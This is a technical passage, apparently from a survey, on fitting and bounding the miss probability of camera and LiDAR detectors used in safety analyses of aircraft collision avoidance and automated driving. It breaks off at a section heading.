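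The first row may exaggerate the effect of the background. Ghosh and colleagues do not say whether the two groups of aircraft were at similar distances. Also, 80% of the targets in their training data were above the horizon and only 19% below, so the network trained on far fewer examples of the harder case.

Kapoor and colleagues controlled the geometry by simulating the same head-on, overtaking and crossing encounters with the intruder above and below the horizon. They ran 12,000 encounters in all, across ten combinations of weather and lighting. Every encounter would have ended in a near collision if the ownship had not manoeuvred. The rates describe the whole closed loop, so they are not miss probabilities, but the manoeuvres were horizontal and the main thing that changed was what the camera saw. The real flights show the same pattern, though there were only twelve. If the background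 made no difference, a split as lopsided as 0 and 4 would still occur about 6% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the failures to the tracker losing aircraft when the background changes quickly, and to biases from the training data.

The evidence from X-Plane fits the symmetry much better, though one printed figure is probably wrong. Smyers and colleagues give detection rates of 91.7% for intruders above and 84.4% for intruders below. The two groups are almost the same size, so the overall rate should be about 88.1%, but it is 90.7%. A rate of 89.7% for intruders below would fit. Their other measure, mean average precision, which combines the detection rate with false reports over a range of thresholds, also shows a small gap, with 0.884 above and 0.847 below.

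The gap may be so small because half the training images in that dataset showed an intruder below, and most of the intruders were less than a kilometre away. The 2022 model also came from X-Plane images and a YOLO detector, so "roughly symmetric" may describe it fairly at short range. But the other studies suggest that the symmetry assumption is badly wrong for a real camera looking for a distant aircraft.

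### Where the intruder falls in the picture

Camera tilt breaks the symmetry between intruders above and below, even without any background. The cameras on ViSafe cover 48° vertically. Suppose one is mounted 10° nose-up, so it sees from 34° above level to 14° below. An intruder 100 metres higher stays in view until it is about 150 metres away, but one 100 metres lower leaves the view at 400 metres. Between those ranges, the detector is certain to miss the lower intruder but may easily detect the higher one. A model based on |h| would give both a miss probability near one half.

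If the tilt varies from image to image and is centred on level, its effect averages out. Corso and colleagues drew the ownship's orientation at random, and Smyers and colleagues drew pitch from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 5°. The effect would not average out for a real aircraft that cruises slightly nose-up.

Detectors can also be less accurate in some parts of the image. *Zone Evaluation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divided images into five nested zones and measured average precision in each. On everyday photographs, a medium-sized YOLOv5 scored 46.7 in the central zone and 36.0 in the outermost one. This pattern alone doesn't break the altitude symmetry if the camera is level, because intruders at +h and −h are equally far from the centre. Tilting the camera moves one of them towards the edge, so the symmetry may no longer hold.

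These scores probably do not carry over to aircraft. To find the cause of the gap, Zheng and colleagues cut 14,976 objects out of photographs, scaled them to one size and pasted them in a three-by-three grid on a black background. The detector did no better in the middle of the grid. Objects that had come from the centre of a photograph were easier to detect wherever they were pasted, which suggests that the gap comes from how people frame their pictures. Images from a simulator that places intruders evenly over the field of view are not framed this way, so they may show much less of this effect.

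Whether a detector performs equally well on the left and right also depends on the balance of its training set. *Towards Spatial Equilibrium Object Detection* (2023) compares the two halves of images and finds that a detector does worse in the half where it had fewer training examples. Adding examples there shrinks the gap. James and colleagues mirrored their training images left to right at random, which makes a network more likely to perform similarly on both sides. Flipping images top to bottom would not work, because it would put the ground overhead.

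### Testing the altitude symmetry

A simple check is to fit the model twice to the same trials, once with h and once with |h|, and compare the two on trials that neither has used. The usual score is the log-likelihood,

L = Σ [ε log m̂(s) + (1 − ε) log(1 − m̂(s))],

where m̂(s) is the fitted miss probability and the sum runs over the held-out trials. A higher score is better. If the version with h scores clearly higher, the symmetry is false.

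A tie between the two versions is weaker evidence. Suppose the true miss probabilities are 0.275 above and 0.325 below, and both versions fit as well as possible. On 2,000 held-out trials, the expected gain from using h is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so the check would often fail to detect this gap of five percentage points. Directly comparing the two sides' miss rates is about twice as sensitive.

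In a simulator the analyst can do better still with mirrored pairs. Render each scene twice, with the intruder at +h and then at −h, and keep the aircraft type, weather, headings and camera angle the same. Pairs with the same result on both sides tell nothing about the difference, so only the others count. If b pairs are missed only below and c only above, symmetry implies that b and c should be about equal, and

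z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

should rarely be larger than 2 in size. Take 1,000 pairs with b = 90 and c = 60. Then z is 2.4, and the estimated gap is (90 − 60)/1,000, or 3 percentage points, with a 95% range from about 0.6 to 5.4. This range is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict, since the analyst can compare it with the gap at which pooling stops being worthwhile.

Another test needs no new images, and the 10,000 trials from 2022 would be enough to run it. *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (2024) develops a family of methods that compare the real data with randomly transformed copies. In the aircraft study the states were uniform, so each h was as likely to be positive as negative. If the symmetry holds, randomly choosing a new sign for h in every trial produces data as plausible as the original. The analyst measures the difference in miss rate between positive and negative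 h, then repeats the measurement on 999 copies with random signs. If the real difference is larger than in 95% of the copies, the symmetry is doubtful.

All of these checks should be run on separate regions of the state space as well as on the total. States where the intruder is out of view or very close give the same result on both sides of the comparison, so many of them in the total can hide a real difference at long range. Refitting with and without a variable also works for ḣ, if the trials varied ḣ and let the camera tilt as it would in flight.

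### Time as a stand-in for size

How large the intruder looks matters a great deal to a detector, and τ gives that only indirectly. For a camera with a focal length of F pixels, an object of size l at distance d covers about

a = F l / d

pixels. The distance is roughly the closing speed times τ, so two intruders at the same τ can differ in apparent size because one is bigger or because one is approaching faster.

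Kapoor and colleagues used this relation to work out their system's reliable range. They started from AirTrack, which had at least a 95% chance of tracking an aircraft out to 700 metres. At that distance, a Bell 407 helicopter, whose frontal diagonal is 4.27 metres, spans about 14 pixels. Requiring 14 pixels for any intruder gives a maximum range of 163.2 times the intruder's frontal diagonal, so F is about 2,285 pixels. The rule is approximate because the 700 metres came from a dataset with many kinds of aircraft, while the size came from one helicopter.

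For the small six-rotor drone in their flight tests, the rule gives 287 metres. The time left at that range depends on how the two aircraft meet:

| Encounter with the six-rotor drone | Closing speed | τ at 14 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 20 m/s | 14 s |
| Crossing | 11.2 m/s | 26 s |
| Overtaking | 5 m/s | 57 s |

The apparent size is the same in every row, but τ varies fourfold. A larger fixed-wing drone reaches 14 pixels at 525 metres, nearly twice as far away, but its approach speed of 40 metres per second leaves only 13 seconds. τ would have predicted detection well in these two head-on tests, but only because the bigger aircraft happened to be faster.

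At τ = 18, an aircraft 10 metres across would cover 16 pixels on the ViSafe camera in the slowest-closing of the 2022 encounters, above the 14-pixel mark, and 12 pixels in the fastest, below it. In the earlier example of overtaking at 10 metres per second, the same aircraft would cover 127 pixels at the same τ.

An alternative is to fit the miss probability to apparent size, with a second input for whether the background is sky or ground. Call the result M(a, b), where b is the background. The risk calculation still needs a function of h and τ, which the analyst can get by averaging:

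m(h, τ) = average of M(F l / √(v²τ² + h²), b) over the sizes l, closing speeds v and backgrounds b expected in service.

If the traffic changes, only the average has to be recomputed, with no new images. The method assumes that distance affects the image only through apparent size. This assumption fails in haze, where a large aircraft far away has less contrast than a small one nearby that covers the same number of pixels.

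### What the omitted variables do

The driving model of Innes and Ramamoorthy takes far more inputs. They used the labels that come with KITTI, a public collection of road scenes:

- vehicle category, as six on-off inputs;
- how much of the vehicle is hidden (none, partly or mostly), as three;
- its position relative to the camera, as three coordinates;
- its rotation about the vertical axis.

The paper gives the total as 14, though these add up to 13. Category indicates a vehicle's approximate size and position gives its distance, so the network can infer apparent size from them. It also receives the left-right coordinate with its sign, so it does not assume that the two sides of the road are alike. Even so, Innes and Ramamoorthy doubt that the labels explain all the variation in detection. Weather, time of day and reflections from the road surface probably matter too.

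The AVOIDDS results of Smyers and colleagues show how much such variables can matter for aircraft. Besides the image test described earlier, they ran the detector in 8,640 simulated encounters, split evenly over the same conditions:

| Condition | Intruders missed | Near mid-air collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 9.5% | 15.8% |
| High cirrus | 7.0% | 13.4% |
| Scattered cloud | 7.7% | 14.2% |
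| Broken cloud | 7.9% | 14.6% |
| Overcast | 8.0% | 13.8% |
| Stratus | 15.4% | 14.2% |
| Palo Alto | 7.0% | 14.4% |
| Boston | 7.8% | 14.7% |
| Oshkosh | 13.4% | 14.0% |
| Reno | 8.8% | 14.1% |
| Cessna Skyhawk | 15.6% | 15.7% |
| King Air C90 | 10.3% | 13.2% |
| Boeing 737-800 | 1.2% | 14.1% |
| Morning (8–10) | 8.9% | 14.0% |
| Midday (10–13) | 9.3% | 14.0% |
| Afternoon (13–15) | 8.6% | 14.4% |
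| Late afternoon (15–17) | 10.3% | 14.9% |

Aircraft type, stratus cloud and region all change the miss rate by far more than chance would explain. Time of day has little effect on this detector, but its training images came from every part of the day. The second network, which was trained only on fair-weather images from Palo Alto taken before three o'clock, had a mean average precision of 0.831 in the early afternoon and 0.657 in the late afternoon. So whether a variable is safe to drop depends on the detector's training as well as the physics of the image.

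Clear sky gave more misses than any kind of cloud except stratus, a result Smyers and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that aircraft blend into the terrain in clear air, or that cloud provides a paler background with more contrast.

The collision rates vary much less than the miss rates, and sometimes in the opposite direction. Oshkosh has nearly twice Palo Alto's miss rate but the lowest collision rate of the four regions, although the regional differences in collision rate are so small that they could easily be chance. The miss rates for Cessnas and 737s differ widely, but their collision rates were 15.7% and 14.1%. One likely reason is that the test images cover the whole field of view, while the result of an encounter depends on the few seconds when a manoeuvre can still work. An analyst choosing which variables to keep should therefore check their effect on collisions as well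 as on misses.

A miss rate averaged over omitted variables is valid only for the mix of conditions in the trials. If 80% of real intruders were Cessnas, 15% King Airs and 5% 737s, the overall miss rate would rise from 9.3% to about 14%. Even an average based on the right mix can be misleading over a whole encounter, because the intruder's aircraft type doesn't change between frames.

Adding aircraft type and closing speed to the 2022 model would have taken little computing time. In the model's straight-line encounters, neither changes before the ownship manoeuvres vertically, and a vertical manoeuvre doesn't change the horizontal closing speed. The analyst could therefore repeat the risk calculation for each combination. Three types and ten closing speeds would require 30 runs of under ten seconds each, for a total of less than five minutes. Getting enough data would be harder, since 10,000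 trials spread over 30 combinations would leave about 333 for each.

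## Fitting a curve or small network to hits and misses

The trials produce a list of states, each marked as a hit or a miss. Fitting turns this list into a function m̂(s) that gives a miss probability for every state, including those with no trials. The usual method sets the function's adjustable numbers, or parameters, to the values that make the observed hits and misses most probable.

### From likelihood to cross-entropy

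For a single trial in state s, the function gives a miss the probability m̂(s) and a hit the probability 1 − m̂(s). Since ε is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, one expression covers both cases:

m̂(s)^ε × (1 − m̂(s))^(1 − ε)

This is the Bernoulli likelihood. If the trials are independent once their states are known, the probability of the whole list is the product of these terms. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is the log-likelihood L used earlier to compare models with h and |h|. Reversing the sign of L and dividing by the number of trials, n, gives

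C = −(1/n) Σ [ε log m̂(s) + (1 − ε) log(1 − m̂(s))].

C is the binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for training a network on yes-or-no outcomes. The parameters that minimise C also maximise L. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign makes C non-negative. Innes and Ramamoorthy print this formula without the minus sign and then minimise it, which would select the worst fit if taken literally. The cross-entropies they report are positive, so the omission is probably a misprint.

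To see why this loss yields a probability, take many trials in one state whose true miss probability is m, and suppose the function predicts q there. The average loss is

c(q) = −m log q − (1 − m) log(1 − q),

and its slope is (q − m)/(q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below m and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest at q = m. In the earlier example of a state with m = 0.25, predicting 0.25 costs 0.56 per trial, predicting 0.5 costs 0.69 and predicting 0.01 costs 1.16. Predicting exactly zero costs infinitely much as soon as one miss occurs.

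A loss that counted wrong labels would be lowest if the model always predicted "hit" in the same state, because "hit" is the right label three times out of four. The risk calculation would then contain no misses in that state. Mean absolute error has the same problem, since its best prediction is 0 whenever m is below one half. Squared error, like cross-entropy, is lowest at q = m.

Even a perfect model has a cross-entropy above zero unless the detector always gives the same result in a given state. In the example, the cross-entropy cannot go below 0.56 because the state does not determine whether the intruder has sky or ground behind it.

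Changing the weights in the loss changes what the function learns. *Focal loss*, which is popular when one outcome is rare, shrinks the penalty on trials that the model already predicts well. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* uses it at a common setting, with extra weights to balance hits and misses. Without the extra weights, when the true miss probability is 0.1, the expected loss at that setting is lowest at a predicted probability of q = 0.31. A network trained this way can still rank vehicles from easy to hard to detect, and the study scores its models mainly on this ranking. For a risk calculation, however, the network's outputs would need to be converted back into probabilities.

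### Counts by zone

The simplest function divides the states into zones and gives each zone one constant. The likelihood is then highest when each constant equals the observed miss rate:

m̂ = misses in the zone / trials in the zone.

This assumes that the miss probability is the same throughout a zone. The traffic study gives counts of this kind for CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector, on the nuScenes street scenes:

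| Distance | Vehicles missed |
|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 3.1% |
| 10–20 m | 6.9% |
| 20–30 m | 22.6% |
| 30–40 m | 43.4% |
| 40–50 m | 64.7% |
| 50–54 m | 79.3% |

Between 20 and 50 metres, the rate rises by about 21 percentage points from one ring to the next. A single value per ring is therefore off by roughly 10 points at the ring's edges. Narrower rings reduce that error but leave fewer trials in each. Cleaveland and colleagues could plot their detection rates in rings only 5 metres wide because they had 181,000 images from 500 simulated approaches to a parked car.

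Piazzoni and colleagues also used nuScenes, and modelled the open-source Apollo perception system by zone. They divided the area around the car into 30° sectors and 10-metre rings, then split each cell by how much of the object was visible: up to 40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or more than 80%. They counted an object as detected if the matching procedure paired it with a reported object within 10 metres.

Each zone has seven parameters. Five describe the error in the reported position. The other two are the probability of detecting an object that the system detected in the previous frame, and the probability of detecting one that it missed. From these two, the long-run miss rate follows. If the system loses a detected object with probability 0.05 per frame and picks up a missed one with probability 0.2, it misses the object 0.05/(0.05 + 0.2) = 20% of the time. (A later section covers how long such misses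 last.)

With so many zones, some have hardly any data. Piazzoni and colleagues assumed that each parameter is probably close to its average in the neighbouring zones, which share an edge and have the same visibility level. A zone with no data takes the neighbours' average, and one with plenty of data stays close to its own value. The effect is much like adding imaginary trials. Suppose the neighbours' average miss rate is 0.3 and counts as ten trials. A zone with two misses in two trials then gets a miss rate of (2 + 3)/(2 + 10) = 0.42 instead of 1, while a zone with 120 misses in 200 trials only moves from 0.60 to 0.59.

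They fitted the model three times, using the front camera alone, the LiDAR alone, and all sensors together, including radar. Straight ahead, the camera's detection rate fell most slowly with distance. The full set of sensors did better than the LiDAR alone beyond 30 metres, but kept only part of the camera's advantage at longer range. Averaging over direction would have hidden the camera's advantage straight ahead, because the camera doesn't cover the sides or rear.

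Smoothing between neighbours is risky at such a boundary because detections just inside the camera's view would raise the estimated detection rate in a thinly sampled zone just outside it.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression replaces the separate zones with one smooth curve. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds of a miss is a straight-line function of the inputs. With distance r as the only input,

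log(m/(1 − m)) = β₀ + β₁r, or equivalently m = 1/(1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁r)).

The miss probability follows an S-shaped curve that crosses one half at r = −β₀/β₁. Each extra metre multiplies the odds of a miss by exp(β₁). The curve has only two parameters, so it takes few trials to fit and is easy to inspect.

Fitting a logistic curve works very well when the true curve is logistic. Cleaveland and colleagues tested it on an artificial detector whose detection probability followed a logistic curve with its midpoint at 35 metres. Safety estimates based on the fitted curve were nearly identical to those based on the true probabilities. When they used a real YOLOv11 network in the CARLA driving simulator, the logistic estimates were wrong at some of the settings they tried. They explain that the uncertainty range around the fit describes the best logistic curve, not the detector. More data would narrow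 that range even if no logistic curve matched the detector.

Engineers who inspect metal parts for cracks have long used the same curve with crack size in place of distance. Annis and Gandossi (2012), in *Influence of Sample Size and Other Factors on Hit/Miss Probability of Detection*, write the detection probability for a crack of size a as

log(d/(1 − d)) = β₀ + β₁a,

or with log(a) in place of a if that fits better. Orientation, shape and the surrounding material also affect detection, but they regard size as the strongest single influence. The closest equivalent for a camera is the number of pixels the hazard covers.

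With fewer than 60 cracks, the fitted curve can slope the wrong way, so that larger cracks appear harder to find, or the fitting procedure may not converge. It fails to converge, for example, when every crack above 2 millimetres is a hit and every smaller one is a miss, because a steeper curve always fits better and β₁ grows without limit. Under the *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data*, an industry standard, results are acceptable only if the fit converges and the model represents the data adequately.

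Another problem is a floor or ceiling. The two-parameter curve always approaches 0 at one end and 1 at the other, but a detector may miss 5% of hazards however close they are, perhaps because of glare. A third parameter, f, can represent this:

m = f + (1 − f)/(1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁r)).

An S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution is a common alternative to the logistic. The two give very different probabilities for rare misses, although they nearly agree over the middle of the range and the website of AFGROW, a program for predicting crack growth, calls them "essentially indistinguishable" for crack detection. If the two curves agree where the miss probability is 0.5 and where it is 0.1, then at three times the distance between those points from the midpoint, the logistic curve gives one miss in 730 and the normal curve about one in 17,000. Ordinary trials contain almost no misses that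 far out, so they cannot show which curve is right.

### A curve from physics: pilots looking for aircraft

Sometimes physics suggests the shape of the curve. Andrews (1989), in *Modeling of Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition*, modelled how pilots spot other aircraft by eye. A pilot searches the sky a little at a time, and the chance of spotting an aircraft in the next instant is proportional to how large it appears. The rate of detection per second is

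λ = β (A/r²) exp(−2.996 r/R),

where A is the visible area of the aircraft, r its distance and β a constant fitted to flight tests. The last factor accounts for haze. R is the visual range, the distance at which an object's contrast with its background falls to 5% of its true value.

The probability of not having seen the aircraft is exp(−Q), where Q is the total of λ over the time spent searching. For an aircraft approaching at constant speed v in perfectly clear air, this becomes

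P(not seen with τ seconds left) = exp(−βA/(v²τ)).

Andrews estimated β as 17,000 from 64 encounters in which pilots had no warning and saw the other aircraft 36 times. The estimate was 140,000 from 66 encounters in which a cockpit display showed pilots where to look and they saw the aircraft 57 times. A small Piper seen from a typical angle has a visible area of about 6.7 square metres. If it closes at 100 metres per second, a pilot without a warning has a 57% chance of not having seen it by 20 seconds before collision. With a warning, the chance is about 1%.

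American accident investigators used the model after a DC-9 airliner and a Piper collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. It gave the airliner's two pilots a 42% chance of seeing the Piper at least 12 seconds before impact. The haze factor lowered this estimate from about 62%, even though the reported visual range was 14 nautical miles.

With such a curve, a single fitted number, β, applies to other aircraft sizes, speeds and weather, provided the assumed search mechanism is right. Andrews limits the model to pilots who search about as well as those in the tests, which may exclude pilots who are busy landing. A neural network processes the whole image in every frame rather than searching a little at a time, so its detection rate need not be proportional to area. An analyst who used this formula for a network would have to check it against trials.

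### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process, the kind of surrogate used in the runway study, does not require the analyst to choose a curve. It assumes only that the log-odds of a miss vary smoothly, so that two states close together have similar values. A common choice for the correlation between the log-odds in states (h, τ) and (h′, τ′) is

exp(−(h − h′)²/(2ℓ_h²) − (τ − τ′)²/(2ℓ_τ²)).

The length scales ℓ_h and ℓ_τ determine how far a trial influences the estimates at surrounding states, and they can be set from the data. If ℓ_h is 50 metres, two states 50 metres apart in height have a correlation of 0.61, and two states 150 metres apart have almost none. Sharing information between nearby states in this way is the continuous counterpart of smoothing between neighbouring zones.

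An exact calculation for 10,000 trials uses a table of 100 million correlations, and doubling the number of trials makes the calculation take about eight times as long. Approximations reduce the computation. A more basic weakness is that the same pair of length scales applies to every state. If they are short enough to follow a sudden change in the miss probability, the function becomes noisy everywhere else.

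### The 2022 network and its cone

Corso and colleagues used a small neural network with two inputs, |h| and τ, for the reasons given in the previous section. It has one hidden layer of ten units and a sigmoid output, which is the same S-shaped function as in logistic regression. Written out, the detection probability is

d(s) = S(b + Σ v_j φ(w_j|h| + u_jτ + c_j)), with j running from 1 to 10.

Here S(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and φ is the function each hidden unit applies, which the paper does not name. Each of the ten hidden units has two weights and an offset, and the output has ten weights and an offset, for a total of 41 parameters. The miss probability is 1 − d(s).

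Logistic regression on the same inputs would have three parameters and would separate likely hits from likely misses with a straight line. The network's hidden units let that boundary curve. With about 244 trials per parameter, the network is unlikely to fit noise. The greater risk is that it is too inflexible to fit a sudden change in the miss rate.

The model's output has such a change. Plotted against h and τ, the detection probability forms a cone, which Corso and colleagues attribute to states outside the camera's field of view. Suppose that a level camera covers 24° above and below its axis and that the aircraft close at 100 metres per second. The intruder is in the picture only if

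|h| < 100τ × tan 24°, or about 45τ.

The limit is 45 metres at τ = 1 and reaches 300 metres, the edge of the modelled range, at τ = 6.7. Beyond this limit, the miss probability is exactly 1, even when the intruder is close enough that the detector would easily find it if the camera pointed at it.

Closing speeds in the simulated encounters range from 78 to 110 metres per second, so at τ = 3 the height limit of the cone lies anywhere between 104 and 147 metres. Between those heights, some intruders are in the picture and others are not, so part of the gradual rise in m(s) at the edge of the cone is real.

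The network blurs the edge further. For its output to go from 0.1 to 0.9 within 10 metres, its log-odds would have to change by 0.44 per metre, which requires large weights. Only about 1% of uniformly sampled trials fall within 10 metres of the edge, so errors there add little to the loss, and the same ten units must also fit how detection fades at long range. The fitted function is therefore likely to overstate misses just inside the cone and to predict some impossible detections just outside it.

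This probably does little harm in the aircraft system, because an intruder within 50 metres of the aircraft's altitude leaves the picture only about a second before the two meet. Human pilots' view of an intruder can also be blocked. Andrews found that in five of the nine encounters where warned pilots never saw the other aircraft, their own aircraft had pitched up to climb, which hid the intruder below.

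One remedy is to calculate the field of view from geometry and fit only the rest:

m(s) = 1 − V(s) d_in(s).

V(s) is the probability that the intruder is in view, averaged over closing speed and camera tilt, and d_in(s) is the probability of detecting it when it is in view. The analyst fits d_in(s) only to trials with the intruder in view, so the network no longer has to reproduce the edge of the field of view. If V is 0.6 and d_in is 0.9, the miss probability is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46.

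Several driving simulations separate the two more simply. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) first checks whether a traffic sign is within the sensor's range and angle, then applies a fixed miss rate of about 10%. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2022), in *CoPEM*, allow a separate detection model for each condition, including position in the field of view. In their experiments, they set the detection rate by hand to equal the visible fraction of the object, so the car detects a half-hidden pedestrian half the time.

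### How much the choice of model matters

Innes and Ramamoorthy compared four models on the same data in 2022. They ran a YOLOv3 detector on the KITTI road photographs and recorded whether it found each of 37,498 obstacles. Their main model was a network with three layers of 20 units, which took the KITTI labels listed earlier as inputs. The others were logistic regression, a constant equal to the average detection rate, and a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single one.

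They used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into five parts, training each model on four and testing it on the fifth, and repeating until every part had served as the test set.

| Model | Cross-entropy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.226 | 0.777 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.238 | 0.726 |
| Logistic regression | 0.244 | 0.688 |
| Constant | 0.260 | 0.5 |

ROC-AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen hit a higher detection probability than a randomly chosen miss. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model that doubled every miss probability could keep the same score. Cross-entropy is more relevant for a risk calculation.

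A constant prediction with a cross-entropy of 0.260 corresponds to a miss rate of about 7%. Using the inputs lowered the cross-entropy by at most 0.034, or 13%. Logistic regression achieved roughly half of that reduction, and a more flexible curve achieved the rest.

Gaps this small can correspond to large differences in risk. For example, a detector might miss 4.5% of easy obstacles and 31.5% of hard ones, with one obstacle in ten being hard. A model that predicted both rates exactly would score 0.227, almost the same as the network, even though the detector is seven times as likely to miss a hard obstacle as an easy one.

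Even so, most of the uncertainty remains after the inputs are known. The most likely reason is that the KITTI labels leave out things such as weather, and a more elaborate model cannot recover the missing information. The Bayesian network did worse than the ordinary one, and Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest that its assumed range of weights may have been too restrictive.

The newer LiDAR study supports this reading. On nuScenes, a plain network that considered each vehicle separately had an AUC of 0.83, and a model that also received information about which other vehicles stood in the line of sight reached about 0.86. In CARLA, where the scenes were more uniform, the same change raised the AUC from 0.86 to 0.94. Complexity alone did not help, since a graph network that received the same line-of-sight information did worse than the plain network on both datasets.

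### A worked fit

Suppose that an analyst runs 100 trials at each of five distances and counts the misses. The numbers are invented. Fitting a logistic curve by maximum likelihood gives

log(m/(1 − m)) = −4.317 + 0.003416r,

with r in metres. The miss probability passes one half at 1,264 metres, and each extra 100 metres multiplies the odds of a miss by 1.41. The residual is the observed count minus the predicted one. Dividing it by the standard deviation expected from chance, √(100 m̂(1 − m̂)), gives the last column.

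| Distance | Misses | Predicted | Residual | Residual / standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 10 | 5.0 | +5.0 | +2.3 |
| 800 m | 14 | 17.0 | −3.0 | −0.8 |
| 1,200 m | 38 | 44.6 | −6.6 | −1.3 |
| 1,600 m | 78 | 75.9 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| 2,000 m | 95 | 92.5 | +2.5 | +0.9 |

The predicted misses add up to 235, exactly the number observed. This match occurs in any logistic regression with an intercept fitted by maximum likelihood, so a correct overall miss rate is no evidence that the curve is right at any particular distance.

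At 400 metres the detector missed twice as many aircraft as the curve predicts, and the squares of the residuals in the last column add up to 8.9. If the curve were correct, a total that large would occur only about 3% of the time. The number of misses barely changes between 400 and 800 metres and then climbs steeply, which suggests that the miss rate levels off at a minimum above zero at short range.

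Adding the floor parameter f and fitting again gives f = 0.085 and predicted counts of 9.5, 14.8, 37.9, 77.3 and 95.5, all within one miss of the data. A close fit is not surprising with three parameters and only five distances, so the analyst should test the floor with new trials at short range. At 200 metres, where there were no trials, the plain logistic curve predicts a miss probability of 0.026 and the curve with a floor predicts 0.089, more than three times as high.

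## Putting bounds on the miss probability

A fitted curve gives a single miss probability for each state, with no measure of its uncertainty. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make the system look safer than it is, and they are common when misses are rare. Suppose the true miss probability in some zone is 0.02 and the analyst runs 50 trials there. There is a 36% chance that the detector misses nothing, which makes the best estimate zero, and the risk calculation then treats a miss as impossible. There is only a 26% chance that the estimate is too high. A smooth curve can avoid estimates of exactly zero, but it can still be too low where it has the wrong shape, as the plain logistic curve appeared to be at 400 metres.

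Cleaveland and colleagues replace the single value with a range, in three steps:

1. Divide the state space into bins, such as 5-metre ranges of distance.
2. In each bin, compute a confidence interval from the trials that fall there.
3. Widen each interval to allow for the change in detection from one side of the bin to the other.

The method uses detection probabilities, but the same steps bound the miss probability. If the detection probability lies between 0.90 and 0.97, the miss probability lies between 0.03 and 0.10.

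### An interval for one bin

The confidence interval they use is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. Take a bin with k misses in n trials, and let α be the allowed chance of error, such as 0.05. The upper limit U is the miss probability at which a result as low as k would be rare, and the lower limit L is the one at which a result as high as k would be rare:

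- P(k or fewer misses, if m = U) = α/2
- P(k or more misses, if m = L) = α/2

With no misses, L is zero and the equation for U becomes (1 − U)ⁿ = α/2, so

U = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

For 0 misses in 300 trials at 95% confidence, the upper limit U is 1 − 0.025^(1/300) = 0.012. The earlier 3/n rule gives 0.010 because it allows the whole 5% error on the upper side. This one-sided limit is enough if a miss is never safer than a detection.

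Simpler intervals are unreliable when misses are rare. The "estimate plus or minus two standard errors" interval has zero width when the data contain no misses. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, also decided against the Wilson interval, a common improvement on it. In finite samples, the Wilson interval can contain the true value less often than its stated confidence, especially when that value is near 0 or 1, as it should be for a good detector. The Clopper-Pearson interval is wider, but its coverage never falls below the stated confidence.

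### Making every bin hold at once

A single 95% interval has up to a 5% chance of excluding the true value. With 40 bins, up to two intervals would exclude their true values on average, and if these failures were independent, the chance that all 40 intervals are correct could be as low as 13%. One failure may invalidate a safety calculation if it is in the bin for the distance where the car has to brake.

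The remedy uses the union bound, by which the chance that at least one interval fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing. Keeping that sum at 0.05 over 40 bins requires α = 0.05/40 = 0.00125 for each bin. The upper limit for 0 misses in 300 trials then rises to 1 − 0.000625^(1/300) = 0.024.

| Misses in 300 trials | One bin at 95% | 40 bins at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.012 | 0 to 0.024 |
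| 3 | 0.002 to 0.029 | 0.0005 to 0.045 |
| 30 | 0.068 to 0.14 | 0.052 to 0.17 |

Adding bins raises the upper limit on the miss probability only slightly, as long as each bin still has 300 trials. Even with 4,000 bins, the limit for a bin with no misses would be only 0.039. Spreading a fixed number of trials over more bins raises the limit much more. In the earlier grid of 400 cells with 25 trials each, a cell with no misses would have an upper limit of 0.32.

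The union bound holds however the interval failures are related. When they are independent, the bound is only slightly conservative: for 40 bins, the exact calculation would allow a failure probability of 0.00128 per bin instead of 0.00125. Scarbro and Mangal point out that the bound is more conservative for a detector with many possible outputs, because the outputs in one state share the same trials and their intervals tend to fail together. A yes-or-no detector needs only one interval per bin.

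The allowed error has to be split among all the intervals in the model. Peper and colleagues test their version on a simulated car that estimates its position from pictures. Their algorithm, as printed, splits the allowed error among the 11 possible estimation errors in a state, but not among the more than 1,000 states. That split alone would not give the whole model the stated confidence.

### Widening the interval within a bin

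The interval in each bin bounds the average miss probability over the states sampled there. Suppose the miss probability rises steadily from 0.1 at one edge of a bin to 0.3 at the other. With plenty of data, the interval might run from 0.19 to 0.21, which contains the average but excludes the miss probability of nearly every state in the bin.

Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a logistic curve to all the trials and use it only to estimate how much detection changes within each bin. The widening is

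δ = (highest fitted value in the bin) − (lowest fitted value in the bin),

and the final interval runs from L − δ to U + δ, cut off at 0 and 1. The true average always lies between the lowest and highest true values, so neither can be further than their difference from it. If the probability changes along a straight line and the trials are evenly spread, the average is in the middle and half of δ would do. That probably explains one of their results with an artificial detector, where 0.7 times the full widening was still enough.

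Narrow bins need little widening but have few trials, and wide bins have the opposite problem. Take the logistic curve fitted at the end of the previous section, and suppose that an analyst spreads 4,000 trials evenly from 0 to 2,000 metres. For a bin centred where the miss probability is one half, with 95% confidence over all the bins together, the interval extends this far on each side:

| Bin width | Bins | Trials per bin | Clopper-Pearson | Widening | Total |
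|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 80 | 50 | 0.236 | 0.021 | 0.257 |
| 100 m | 20 | 200 | 0.108 | 0.085 | 0.193 |
| 400 m | 5 | 800 | 0.046 | 0.329 | 0.375 |

The 100-metre bins do best here. With more trials, the best width would be smaller, but more bins make the safety calculation slower because the model has more states. The bins can also vary in width, and Cleaveland and colleagues suggest setting the edges so that every bin holds the same number of trials.

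### From intervals to a range for safety

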